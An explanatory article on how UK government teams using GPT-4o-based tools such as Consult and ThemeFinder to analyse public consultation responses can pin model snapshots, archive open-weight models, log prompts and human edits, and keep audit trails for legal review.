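# Snapshot pinning, prompt logging and audit trails for AI-assisted public consultations

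## How a language model analyses a consultation, and what an inspector may ask

Snapshot pinning, prompt logging and audit trails are ways of keeping records when a government uses a large language model to sort the written answers to a public consultation into themes and count them. This use is fairly new. In a public consultation, a government body describes something it is considering and invites comment before it decides. A spreadsheet can count the answers to tick-box questions, but somebody has to read the free-text answers.

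Analysts working by hand usually read a sample of the answers and list the recurring themes. They then train a team to use the list, and the team reads every answer and marks which themes it mentions. The final report gives the counts. The UK government runs 500 or 600 consultations a year (its own documents differ), and some draw more than 100,000 responses. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts the cost of analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation. DSIT's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built a tool called Consult to do much of the sorting with a language model.

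### Why officials must show that they considered the responses

English law sets four conditions for a fair consultation, known as the Gunning principles. The public body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage. It must explain the reasons for its proposals well enough for people to respond intelligently, and give them enough time to do so. When it decides, it must conscientiously take the responses into account. The High Court adopted these conditions in *R v London Borough of Brent, ex parte Gunning* (1985), and the Supreme Court endorsed them in *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

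The label on a document does not settle whether the principles apply. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), with Lady Justice Laing giving the lead judgment, the Court of Appeal reversed a ruling that had treated a government survey of disabled people as a consultation. *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, covers a later case in which the court found that the principles did not apply to one question because it contained no explicit proposal. The legal duty may therefore not cover every use of the software. i.AI has also run Consult on a call for evidence, which may or may not put a proposal to the public.

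Language models put the last Gunning principle, conscientious consideration, under strain. A minister with thousands of responses reads a summary of them, so conscientious consideration depends on the summary. The Consultation Institute, a UK body that trains and advises public authorities on consultation, argues in *AI in consultation analysis* that the legal requirement has not been met if an AI tool has misdescribed or left out what people wrote, regardless of the final report. That is probably too strict for small errors, which human analysts also make, but it is hard to dispute for a summary that drops a major objection.

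### The pipeline, step by step

Consult consists of an application where officials view and correct results, and ThemeFinder, an open-source Python package that sends text to the model and collects its output.

The Scottish Government ran the first live consultation to use them, from 20 December 2024 to 14 February 2025, on how it should regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Gunning is an English authority, so the case illustrates the method here and not the law. The government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports 2,207 responses, from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six questions asked for free text. Officials removed names and other identifying details and passed the answers to i.AI.

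DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record of May 2025, describes a six-step pipeline. Consultation questions are often short and depend on pages of background, so the first step is question expansion, in which the model rewrites the question with context from the consultation's aims so that it makes sense alone. The second step is sentiment analysis, in which the model labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.

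In theme generation, the model proposes themes from the responses. The answers are too long to fit into one prompt (the text sent to the model), so the software splits them into batches and asks for themes from each. The 2025 version used the sentiment labels to form the batches. This produces dozens of overlapping lists, and the condensation step merges the duplicates. The refinement step then rewords the remaining themes so that none takes a stance for or against. DSIT's examples, from an imagined consultation on junk food advertising, include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". In the last step, theme mapping, the model marks which themes each answer mentions, if any, and gives a reason for its choice. An answer can have several themes.

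Officials intervened twice in the Scottish case. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four of them reviewed the themes before mapping. For each question, an official read the proposed themes, a longer list from before the final condensation, and some example answers. The group asked for themes to be merged, split, added or renamed. An i.AI engineer made the changes, using Consult to keep the wording neutral and find new examples, and the group repeated the review until everyone agreed. The result was the approved theme list, which is the set of themes that officials have corrected and accepted before mapping begins. After mapping, six reviewers divided the answers among them, read every one and corrected the labels. They added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times.

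The package has since changed. In the current code, published in the *API reference*, the main function no longer expands questions or analyses sentiment. It takes the answers in the order supplied and ends with a new step, detail detection, which picks out answers containing specific evidence. It also runs straight from refinement to mapping, so a team that wants officials to approve the list before mapping must run the stages separately. But the description accompanying release 0.8.2 of *ThemeFinder* still has sentiment analysis as the first stage. Anyone who reconstructed a run from that description would get it wrong, which is a good reason to record the software version and keep the code.

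### How many calls, and what could change the result

The package's default batch sizes allow a rough estimate of the number of model calls. If all 2,207 respondents had answered every question, theme generation, with 50 answers per batch, would take 45 calls per question. Mapping and detail detection use batches of 20, so each would take 111. The total would be 267 calls per question and about 1,600 for all six questions, plus a few for condensation and refinement.

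This is an upper limit, because people skip questions. Reviewers in the Scottish case used the label "Other" 793 times, which Makinson and colleagues equate with 14% of responses. That implies about 5,700 answers across the six questions, for which the same arithmetic gives about 700 calls. The run in early 2025 included a sentiment step and may have used other batch sizes, so neither figure is a count of the calls i.AI's software actually sent.

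| Step | Calls per question, at most | What can change its output, apart from model, prompt and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Question expansion (2025 only) | no current default | The background text supplied |
| Sentiment analysis (2025 only) | no current default | Which answers share a batch, if the software batches them |
| Theme generation | 45 | The order of the answers; which 50 share a batch; batches that fail |
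| Condensation | a few | A random shuffle of the themes between passes |
| Refinement | 1 | The order and wording of the condensed themes |
| Approval by officials | outside the package | Who takes part; what they merge, split or drop |
| Theme mapping | 111 | The approved theme list; which 20 answers share a batch |
| Detail detection (current only) | 111 | Which 20 answers share a batch |

The model matters to every row that involves a call. i.AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o through an API hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. With a hosted API, a user sends text to a model running on the provider's machines and gets text back. The alternative is a model with open weights, which means anyone may download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it themselves.

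Providers update their models, so the name "GPT-4o" covers more than one. A snapshot is one dated release with a fixed identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a general name, such as gpt-4o, that the provider can point to a different snapshot. Pinning means calling a snapshot instead of the alias, so that the model does not change unnoticed when the provider releases a new one. DSIT entered "2024-02-01 - API Version" in the field for the model version. That date identifies the request format and cannot identify the model, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024.

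The prompts are easier to trace because i.AI publishes its templates with the code. But each run fills gaps in the template with its own question, themes and answers, and a user can replace the standing instructions.

The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token (a word or word fragment). The sample code for ThemeFinder sets it to zero, so the model takes the most likely token, but chance still enters the pipeline elsewhere. While more than 30 themes remain, the code condenses them in repeated passes and shuffles them after each pass. The package doesn't set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence a random number generator produces and would make the shuffle repeatable. Two runs on the same answers can therefore send the model prompts with the themes in a different order, unless the user sets a seed from outside the package. A separate problem is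 nondeterminism, where the same model can return different outputs for identical requests.

The order and batching of answers affect the model's input, which is easy to overlook. In mapping, the model receives 20 answers in one prompt, so each answer appears with 19 others. If a clerk sorts the spreadsheet by date instead of by reference number, nearly every prompt changes even though the answers are the same. Failures can also change the input. The main function returns a list of the answers it could not process during mapping, but it discards the equivalent list from theme generation. A batch of 50 answers could therefore fail and have no influence on the themes, and the function's output would not show it.

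Human edits may matter more than any of this. Scottish reviewers split one theme covering all protected characteristics (the traits, such as age and disability, on which equality law forbids discrimination) into a theme for each, which changed what the final tables could show. They also came to regret some of their cuts, since most of the points they filed under "Other" during mapping had been on the model's original long list.

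### Scale of use, and no ruling yet

DSIT is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. According to the government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), demand exceeded capacity in July 2026, and a full cross-government rollout is planned for 2027. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a trial for the Department for Work and Pensions in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a separate pilot, supported by the housing ministry, on responses to local development plans.

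The Scottish pilot included a check of every answer, which ministers do not intend to keep for large consultations. The press release announcing the Scottish results, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, said that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing each response. Officials would still use a dashboard to review the themes and how responses were sorted. On the same day, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

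The Consultation Institute's *Can AI Transform Public Consultation Without Losing Trust?* points out that no court had tested an AI-assisted consultation. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, happens after the consultation, when the model may be several versions out of date or no longer available. A human analyst can explain old work to a judge, but the Institute leaves open whether anyone could restore the exact model or get the same output from it. It advises recording the model version, the configuration, the prompts and a full trail of the analysis. The Institute sells training on legal risk and so has some interest in stressing it, but the point about timing holds regardless.

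As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI-assisted consultation, so lawyers have to argue from general principles. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) starts from the *Tameside* case of 1976, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. Huq argues that where officials rely heavily on an AI system, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The standard is lenient, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Even so, an authority that kept no records and ran no checks would have little evidence to offer in its defence.

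### Three questions for an inspector

An inspector, who might be a judge, an auditor or a respondent who thinks the report misread them, may ask what was done. They can check this in the audit trail, the ordered record of inputs, model calls, outputs and human edits that links responses to the report. It would normally include a run manifest, a file that lists everything fixed for one run: model identifier, prompts, settings, software version and input files. It would also include intermediate outputs, which are anything the pipeline produces between the raw responses and the final report, such as draft themes or per-response labels. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, changes if the file changes, so it helps to show that nobody has altered the record. With the model's outputs on file, an inspector can carry out a replay, recomputing the results from them without calling a model.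 ThemeFinder does not guarantee any of this. In i.AI's notes for its own developers, *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, logging model calls is an optional extra that the user sets up outside the package.

An inspector may ask whether the analysis would come out the same again. Answering this requires a rerun, which means sending the same inputs to a model again. A replay is not enough because it involves no model. The result of a rerun depends on whether the old snapshot still exists and how consistently it behaves.

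Whether the analysis was a fair account of the responses is a matter for people who read the responses and compare. Evaluators often report the comparison as an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of agreement with reference labels, which combines how many true labels were found with how many assigned labels were right. (The Scottish run scored 0.76 against its reviewers.)

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. In the Scottish run, the model assigned "Other", the label for a relevant point missing from the theme list, 47 times, while the reviewers assigned it 793 times. The reviewers said they sometimes used it by mistake or for answers that were merely negative, which explains part of the gap. But even if i.AI had logged every prompt and a rerun had reproduced every label, the model's count would have been the same.

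## The case for an analysis that can be rerun: pinned snapshots and archived weights

Scientists have long tested computed results by giving somebody else the data and the program and seeing whether they get the same numbers. People who want repeatable government analyses apply the same test to consultations. If a department reports that 412 respondents worried about cost, an outsider should be able to run the same model on the same answers and get 412, or close to it.

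Stored labels can't prove that they came from the model the department named, since anyone could have typed them in. Even a complete log can't show how the model would have labelled inputs it was never given, but a working copy of the model can. If a disability charity suspects that the model misread answers written in very simple English, its expert can rewrite fifty of them in a more formal style, run both versions through the same prompts and compare the labels. If a campaign group thinks the order of the spreadsheet made its objection less prominent, an expert can shuffle the rows and run the analysis again.

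### The scholars' argument for open models

Academics have been making this case for about as long as ChatGPT has existed. In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, Spirling (2023) asked how anyone repeating a study could know that the model's training data would be the same, "or even whether the technology will still be supported". A follow-up by Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, puts the burden of proof on researchers who choose a closed model. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) weighed the merits and limits of such models for social science in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) would like their field to prioritise open models and standardise what researchers report, as they argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede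 scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

According to *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), most studies that labelled text with a language model had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and few explained the choice.

In a 2024 study, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same labelling tasks to the same models over several months and compared the variation with that of crowd workers, people hired online to do the same job. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) report in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the models in that study varied more than the workers did. The exception was a copy of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which ran on the researchers' own machine and varied less than the workers.

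Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but think the comparison was lopsided. It compared several models with only one pool of workers, and nobody knows how consistent the human results would be with three new research assistants each month. They also propose a looser standard, in which a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results. A department following it might run the mapping ten times and publish the range. If the counts for the cost theme ranged from 396 to 421, a later rerun that found 405 would support the report and one that found 250 would not. This seems the most anyone can reasonably ask of a hosted model.

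In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of when a closed model is acceptable. They limit their argument against closed models to research whose conclusions about a model should hold for its future behaviour. A consultation team wants to know what a particular set of people wrote and draws no conclusions about GPT-4o itself, so the argument may not fully carry over to government. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models for a one-off output that someone can verify, such as a mathematical proof.

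A theme list comes fairly close to meeting that standard, because it is short and officials can compare it with a set of answers. Theme mapping is further off, because checking thousands of labels means reading thousands of answers, which the department bought the model to avoid. Officials in the Scottish pilot read every answer, so GPT-4o was a defensible choice there even by this standard, but it will be harder to defend in large consultations where nobody reads them all.

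There is also a case for holding government to a stricter standard than research. A scholar who doubts a paper can collect new data, but a respondent can't hold another consultation, and the decision binds people who never agreed to the method. The record of human coding argues the other way, since it never met even the ordinary standard: nobody can rerun the analysis of a consultation that temporary staff sorted in 2015. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, a chapter about economics research, likewise treats commercial language models as a new case of an old difficulty with licensed software and online services, and notes that researchers can preserve the discrete outputs. Palmer and colleagues' demand therefore seems to carry over best: a department may use a closed model, but it should say why.

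### Pinning on a hosted service

On OpenAI's own service, the request itself names the model, so pinning only takes writing the snapshot's identifier in place of the alias.

Azure, which i.AI used, works differently. The customer first creates a deployment, a named slot that holds one version of one model, and then sends requests to it. In Microsoft's reference pages, the address of each request contains the deployment's name and a date called the API version, but neither identifies the snapshot. The API version is what Microsoft calls the contract between the customer's code and the model, and it covers things such as the settings a program may send. Microsoft can replace the weights behind a deployment without changing this contract. People easily confuse the API version with the snapshot version because both are dates in the same format.

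Pinning a deployment involves setting its upgrade policy as well as choosing a snapshot. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists the options for standard deployments. Under OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable, Azure moves the deployment to a newer snapshot within two weeks of making that snapshot the default. Under OnceCurrentVersionExpired, which applies if the customer hasn't set a policy, the deployment keeps its snapshot until Microsoft retires it and then moves to the current default. Only NoAutoUpgrade rules out a switch, and a deployment with that setting returns errors from the retirement date.

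For a consultation, an outage is much better than a silent model upgrade, because the team learns from the error that its model has gone. A silent upgrade from the August 2024 snapshot to the November one, to use Microsoft's own example, could leave half the answers mapped by one snapshot and half by the other, while the code, deployment name and API version stayed the same. Automatic upgrades make sense for most businesses because an outage is their worst outcome, and Microsoft recommends them for teams in early testing.

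Even with the snapshot pinned, the rest of the service can also change. Michaelov and colleagues note that a hosted model comes with other components, such as hidden instructions and filters, and that a user can't separate their effects from the model's. In July 2024, for example, new Azure OpenAI deployments began to receive a new default content filter while existing ones kept the old one, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. If someone reran an analysis on a new deployment of the same snapshot, the filter might block an answer the original run had accepted. That could easily happen in a consultation on domestic abuse or knife crime, so the run manifest should include the filter settings.

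Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could largely fix the versioning problem by letting users name an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and assuring users it will do both. As of March 2026, they knew of no provider that did all three.

### The model field in Consult's transparency record

The UK government has a template for this kind of information, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies use it to describe their algorithmic tools, and the records are published on the government website. According to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), central departments have had to complete it, in phases, since March 2024. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly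 with the public. By early May 2025 there were 59 records. A new version of the template that month refined the prompts for each field and made it easier to use for ready-made models such as GPT-4o.

DSIT published the record for Consult on 14 May 2025. It usefully describes each step and gives the results of a test against human labellers. But the date in its "Model version" field, 2024-02-01, identifies an API release rather than a model. That release added support for features such as speech recognition and image generation, according to Microsoft's release notes.

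The mistake may have come from the software's settings. *ThemeFinder* needs an API version and a deployment name to connect to Azure, and its sample code gives the model's name as "gpt-4o". An official who filled in the form from those settings would have found only one date, which was the API version's and not the model's.

Three GPT-4o snapshots fit the entry. The record covers a tool that i.AI tested in November 2024 and used on the Scottish responses in early 2025, so the possible snapshots depend on which run an inspector is checking. The dates in the table come from Microsoft's later release notes.

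| Snapshot | When Azure customers got it | Could i.AI have used it in the November 2024 test? | Could i.AI have used it for the Scottish responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | December 2024 | No | Yes |

Readers can't tell whether the model DSIT tested was the one that sorted the Scottish answers. If the deployment upgraded automatically in between, the published test results are for a different snapshot.

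An adequate entry would have taken two or three lines. The snapshot, filter and dates here are made up:

> The analysis used GPT-4o, snapshot 2024-08-06, on a standard Azure OpenAI deployment from 17 February to 14 March 2025. The settings were API version 2024-02-01, upgrade policy NoAutoUpgrade and content filter DefaultV2.

The API version is still worth recording because it affects what a team can log. For instance, the release that replaced version 2024-02-01 let programs request the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, which would help an inspector spot labels that were close calls.

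Azure displays the snapshot on the deployment's details page, and a program can request it along with the upgrade policy and the date of the last change. A customer who asked Microsoft for help with a different model pasted in the whole panel, which showed the snapshot, the upgrade policy and the retirement date. A team could save these details before the first call of a run and again after the last. If the two copies match, the deployment probably didn't change during the run.

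Filling in ATRS records more fully would not be enough, because each record describes a tool, and departments use Consult for many consultations. The snapshot for each consultation has to go in that consultation's run manifest.

### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

A pinned snapshot on a hosted service lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. A department that downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model, to store a copy if the licence allows, and to report the hardware and software. A full archive would contain:

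- The weight files, with a hash for each. A model's developer can replace the files on a download site without changing the model's name, and the hashes would reveal it.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and turns them into the numbers the model takes as input. With a different tokenizer, the same prompt becomes different numbers.
- The chat template, the pattern of special markers that separates the standing instructions from the user's text. People tend to forget it because the software applies it out of sight.
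- The numerical precision. Many people run compressed copies that store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. These are smaller and faster, and they can give different answers.
- The inference software, meaning the program that runs the model, with its exact version and settings.
- A description of the hardware, including the type and number of graphics cards, because different cards can round numbers differently.
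- The licence, which determines whether the department may give a copy to a court's expert or to the public.

i.AI already does something similar for its own code. The download page for release 0.8.2 of ThemeFinder gives a hash for each file and identifies the exact state of the source code from which i.AI built it.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that companies own the main download sites for open models, including Hugging Face and GitHub. They suggest Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, as a possible non-profit alternative. A public body would be wise to keep its own copy of the archive as well.

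An experiment by Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, suggests that the last few items on the list matter. The researchers had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes each one to any of several hosting companies. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for about a million classifications in all. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. Differences between hosts explained only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of it arose within a single host. On the researchers' own hardware, with the temperature at zero, every repeat gave the same label.

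A department that wants identical labels from a rerun needs control of the machine as well as the weights, and perhaps software designed to give repeatable output. Michaelov and colleagues recommend hosted open-weight models as a cheap option and hold that they solve the versioning problem. With these models, the department knows which weights to ask for, but it doesn't control the machine that runs them.

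*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) goes much further, proposing that developers disclose everything needed to rebuild a model from its training data, bit for bit. Hatta wants this for future self-improving systems in areas such as government procurement. A consultation needs less, because an inspector only has to check that the archived weights produce the same labels, and can do so without knowing how the weights were trained. Hatta also proposes independent bodies that rerun models and publish hashes of the results, which would be more useful here. Such a body could confirm a consultation's labels without publishing anyone's answers.

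### What it would cost

The storage a model needs, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 70 billion weights would need 140 GB, and one with a trillion would need 2,000 GB, which still fits on a single hard disk.

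The cost of running it is harder to estimate. At the package's default batch sizes, the Scottish consultation needs about 700 calls, each assumed to involve 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A graphics card has to read every weight from its memory to produce each token, so a card that reads 1,000 GB a second can produce about 60 tokens a second with this model if it handles one request at a time. The 700,000 tokens of output would then take a little over three hours, and processing the input might add 15 minutes. At an assumed rent of £2 an hour for the card, the rerun would cost about £7.

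For a consultation where 100,000 people each answered six questions, the same assumptions give 72,000 calls, 350 hours and £700. A department could split the work among several cards to finish sooner. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small next to the £100,000 that analysis by hand can cost.

The larger expense is staff. Michaelov and colleagues concede that running an open model locally takes expertise and computing power that many users don't have. Someone in the department would have to be able to restart the archived system two or three years later, possibly on a graphics card that is no longer sold. An untested archive may not restart, so it makes sense to do one rerun from it before the report comes out.

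### Whether an open model is good enough

The usual objection to open models is that the best closed ones are better, and that respondents deserve the best reading of what they wrote. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, describe a tension between the norms of replication and the appeal of the newest models, and ask whether labelling text always needs the state of the art. They counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025, so a department that always wanted the best would have changed the model it used for analysis four times in that period.

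Michaelov and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that reported performance alone is generally a poor reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't examine such models properly. That is a fair warning about developers' benchmark scores, but it is a weaker argument against a department that has tried both kinds of model on its own consultation and found that the closed one did better.

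DSIT's November 2024 test gives some idea of how good theme mapping has to be. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. On themes, GPT-4o agreed with the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two advisers did so 70–73% of the time. The advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time. These figures give no credit for partial matches, so they understate everyone's performance. DSIT concluded that one adviser did better than the model and the other did about as well. The second conclusion is a little generous to the model, which trailed both advisers by at least eight points, because with 600 answers chance would account for a gap of only about five.

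An open model therefore doesn't need to be as good as the objection implies. To replace GPT-4o in Consult, it has to match that 2024 model, not the best closed model available now. That means agreeing with a senior official about 62% of the time, while matching an ordinary official would take about 70% agreement.

Finding out wouldn't take long, because the ThemeFinder documentation lists Llama and Mistral models as compatible, and the team could send the same answers to an open model with few changes to the code. Stoltz and colleagues recommend roughly this to social scientists, advising them to start with a small, open model and test the whole pipeline on their own task. The labels that the advisers and their senior colleague produced in 2024 would make a fairer test than the Scottish ones. The Scottish labels are plentiful, but reviewers made them by correcting GPT-4o's output, so any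 mistake they overlooked would count in GPT-4o's favour. i.AI would probably also have to adjust the prompts, which its engineers refined while working with GPT-4o.

If the open model did clearly worse, the department should use the closed one, because being able to reproduce a misreading doesn't correct it. But it could still use an archived open model for the mapping, which produces the published counts, and have a closed model propose only the themes, since officials review that list anyway. The main risk is that the closed model leaves out a theme. Officials can easily miss an omission when they review a list, and rerunning the mapping with the same list would leave the theme out again.

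## The case for a complete record of the original run: prompts, outputs and human edits

Suppose a minister drops a proposal because 412 respondents worried about its cost, and an expert reruns the analysis two years later and gets 405. The expert can't tell from the new figure whether the old one misled the minister, because the new figure comes from a different analysis that the minister never saw. To find out what happened in the original analysis, the expert needs the prompts the software sent, the replies it got and the changes officials made to them.

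This is the main argument for keeping a complete record, and it fits how courts review decisions. In judicial review, the judge mostly looks at the material the decision-maker had at the time. An appeal court reads the trial transcript and doesn't ask witnesses to repeat their evidence word for word.

Rerunning an archived model also can't reproduce the work people did in the original run. The Scottish results depended on officials' discussions of the themes and on more than 2,400 corrections to the labels. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, reviewers left the model's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, according to the UK government's evaluation, which means they changed them for roughly 24,000.

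A respondent who wrote that they couldn't afford the bus to the clinic may not care whether the total was 412 or 405, but they want to know whether the software processed their answer, how the model labelled it and whether anybody changed the label. They can find this out only from the record of the original run.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want such a record to include human approvals as well as technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from a chatbot has to piece the facts together from configuration files, software logs and email threads. A consultation team could easily be in the same position, with its prompts in a code repository, its labels in a spreadsheet and its reasons for dropping a theme in someone's inbox.

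### What to log for each call

The run manifest describes the run as a whole. The log needs an entry for each model call and each human edit. The examples in this table are made up.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2025, 14:07:22 UTC | Had officials approved the theme list by then? |
| Step and call number | Mapping, call 75 | Where does the call belong in the run? |
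| Model requested | Deployment "consult-mapping" | What did the team ask for? |
| Model returned | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Which snapshot does the provider say it used? |
| Rendered prompt | Full text | What exactly did the model read? |
| Settings as sent | Temperature 0, no seed | How much chance did the team allow? |
| Response identifiers | 1481 to 1500, in order | Which answers shared the prompt? |
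| Raw output | Full text | What did the model reply, before software or people changed anything? |
| Retries and failures | Second attempt; first reply left out 1490 | Did the software lose any answers? |
| Software commit | 3f9a2c1, no unsaved changes | Which code built the prompt and read the reply? |
| Human edit (separate entry) | Reviewer 4 added "travel" to 1482: "can't afford the bus" | Who changed the model's label, and why? |

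Some of these fields look redundant but are needed when something goes wrong. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a comparison of models run on the researchers' own machine through the program Ollama. The first time Ollama loaded two of the models, it automatically switched them to new weight files, so each model's first responses came from the old file and the rest from the new one. The researchers had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their original report gave the wrong ones. They now check the hashes again after each part of a comparison and plan to store one with every response. On a hosted service, the nearest equivalent is the model name returned with each reply.

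The same researchers couldn't reproduce a 57% score they had published. They hadn't kept the individual outputs. They recorded the commit, which identifies a saved state of the code, at the end of the run, but the run had begun before that commit existed. They also discarded the flag that would have revealed unsaved changes. A team should therefore record the commit and the flag before the first call.

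The settings in a configuration file can differ from those sent in the request. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, set a sampling limit called top_p to 1.0, but the connecting software omitted it from requests by design. The study didn't send three other settings, so the provider's defaults applied. A provider can change its defaults, so the log should contain the request as sent.

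Teams are most tempted to throw away the raw output, because the model's replies seem useless once the software has extracted the labels. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), a study of computer code rewritten by language models, still has the results for 1,268 of the rewrites, but nobody can reconstruct the rewritten files. A department that kept only its labels would likewise have counts but could not check whether its software had misread one of the model's replies. It would also lose the reason Consult asks the model to give for each label.

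The log needs to record failed calls as well as successful ones. According to DSIT, Consult resends requests that the service rejects for exceeding its rate limit, and it checks that each reply has the expected structure. If a log contains only the successes, an inspector can't tell whether the failures were random or mostly involved certain kinds of answer, such as long ones or ones about violence that a content filter blocked. Each call also needs a number, because ThemeFinder sends up to ten calls at once by default and the replies can arrive in a different order from the spreadsheet.

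The record should cover human edits in as much detail as the model's output, because people make mistakes too. In DSIT's 2024 test, the two advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting labels in the wrong place. If a team finds that a reviewer misunderstood a theme, it can find and reverse that reviewer's edits, provided it recorded who made them. A staff code is enough for this; the record doesn't need names. Requiring a written explanation for each of 24,000 label changes would be excessive, so reviewers could pick a reason from a short menu and write explanations only for changes to the theme list.

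### Prompt templates and rendered prompts

A rendered prompt is the complete text the model receives after the software has filled the gaps in a template. A simplified template for theme mapping might read:

> Question: {question}. Themes: {themes}. For each response below, list the letters of the themes it mentions. {responses}

The rendered prompt would contain the consultation question, every theme with its letter and description, and 20 people's answers. Someone who has only i.AI's published template doesn't know which 20 answers went together or how officials worded the themes.

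A careful engineer could probably rebuild the rendered mapping prompts from the template, the approved theme list and the original spreadsheet in its original order. The condensation prompts may be impossible to rebuild because the code in the *API reference* shuffles the themes randomly between passes. Unless the team set a seed or saved the shuffled list, nobody can work out the order in which the model received them.

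The raw output is just as hard to interpret without the rendered prompt. ThemeFinder labels the refined themes with letters in sequence, from A to Z and then AA, AB and so on, and the theme labelled "B" in one run may be "F" in the next. If a reply assigns "B" and "F" to answer 1482, a reader needs the theme list from that run to interpret it. Saving the rendered prompt preserves that list.

Saving everything takes very little space. If each call involves 5,000 tokens of input and output combined (about 20,000 characters), as assumed in the earlier cost estimate, the Scottish consultation's roughly 700 calls would fill 14 MB, and the 72,000 calls for a consultation with 100,000 respondents would fill 1.4 GB. A department may not be able to publish the full log, because the rendered prompts contain people's answers, but it can still keep it.

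Teams have a practical reason to keep their own copies, because a provider can close the service that stores the originals. OpenAI had let developers store a prompt on its servers and send only an identifier with each request. On 3 June 2026, it gave notice that it would shut this feature down on 30 November and advised customers to move their prompts into their own code. After the shutdown, a log containing only the identifiers would point to prompts its owner could no longer fetch. ThemeFinder's prompts come with the package, so i.AI doesn't need the feature, but a team that built its own tool might well have used it. OpenAI set the same closing date for its evaluations dashboard, where a team might have kept its test results.

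Suppliers also delete data on purpose. Talk London's *AI public disclosure statement* covers trials of AI analysis on City Hall's online forum, in which anonymised data is automatically deleted within 30 days of the instruction to analyse it. This is sensible for privacy, but claimants in England normally have up to three months to apply for judicial review. A public body on these terms therefore needs to export its record before the supplier's copy is deleted. Talk London keeps ownership of all the data and outputs, which should allow it to export them.

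### The approved theme list as a checkpoint

A consultation's approved theme list serves as a checkpoint, a saved state from which a program can restart without repeating earlier work. ThemeFinder's mapping function takes the answers, the question and a list of themes, so anyone can call it without running theme generation first.

With the original list of labels, an inspector can run the mapping again and compare it with the first run label by label. Without the list, the inspector would have to start from the raw answers. The model might then propose "affordability" where the original run had "cost to patients" and "cost to clinics", and the two sets of counts would not be comparable. Reusing the list also saves work, because the inspector doesn't have to repeat the generation calls and the officials don't have to meet again.

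Other tools divide the work at the same point. The UK government's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes a tool in which several language models together propose themes, people review them, and the models map the answers to the validated list. The log for such a tool would need to record each model's reply separately, along with the rule for combining them. Talk London limits AI further, to sorting comments into categories that its analysts have defined, so its analysis starts from the checkpoint.

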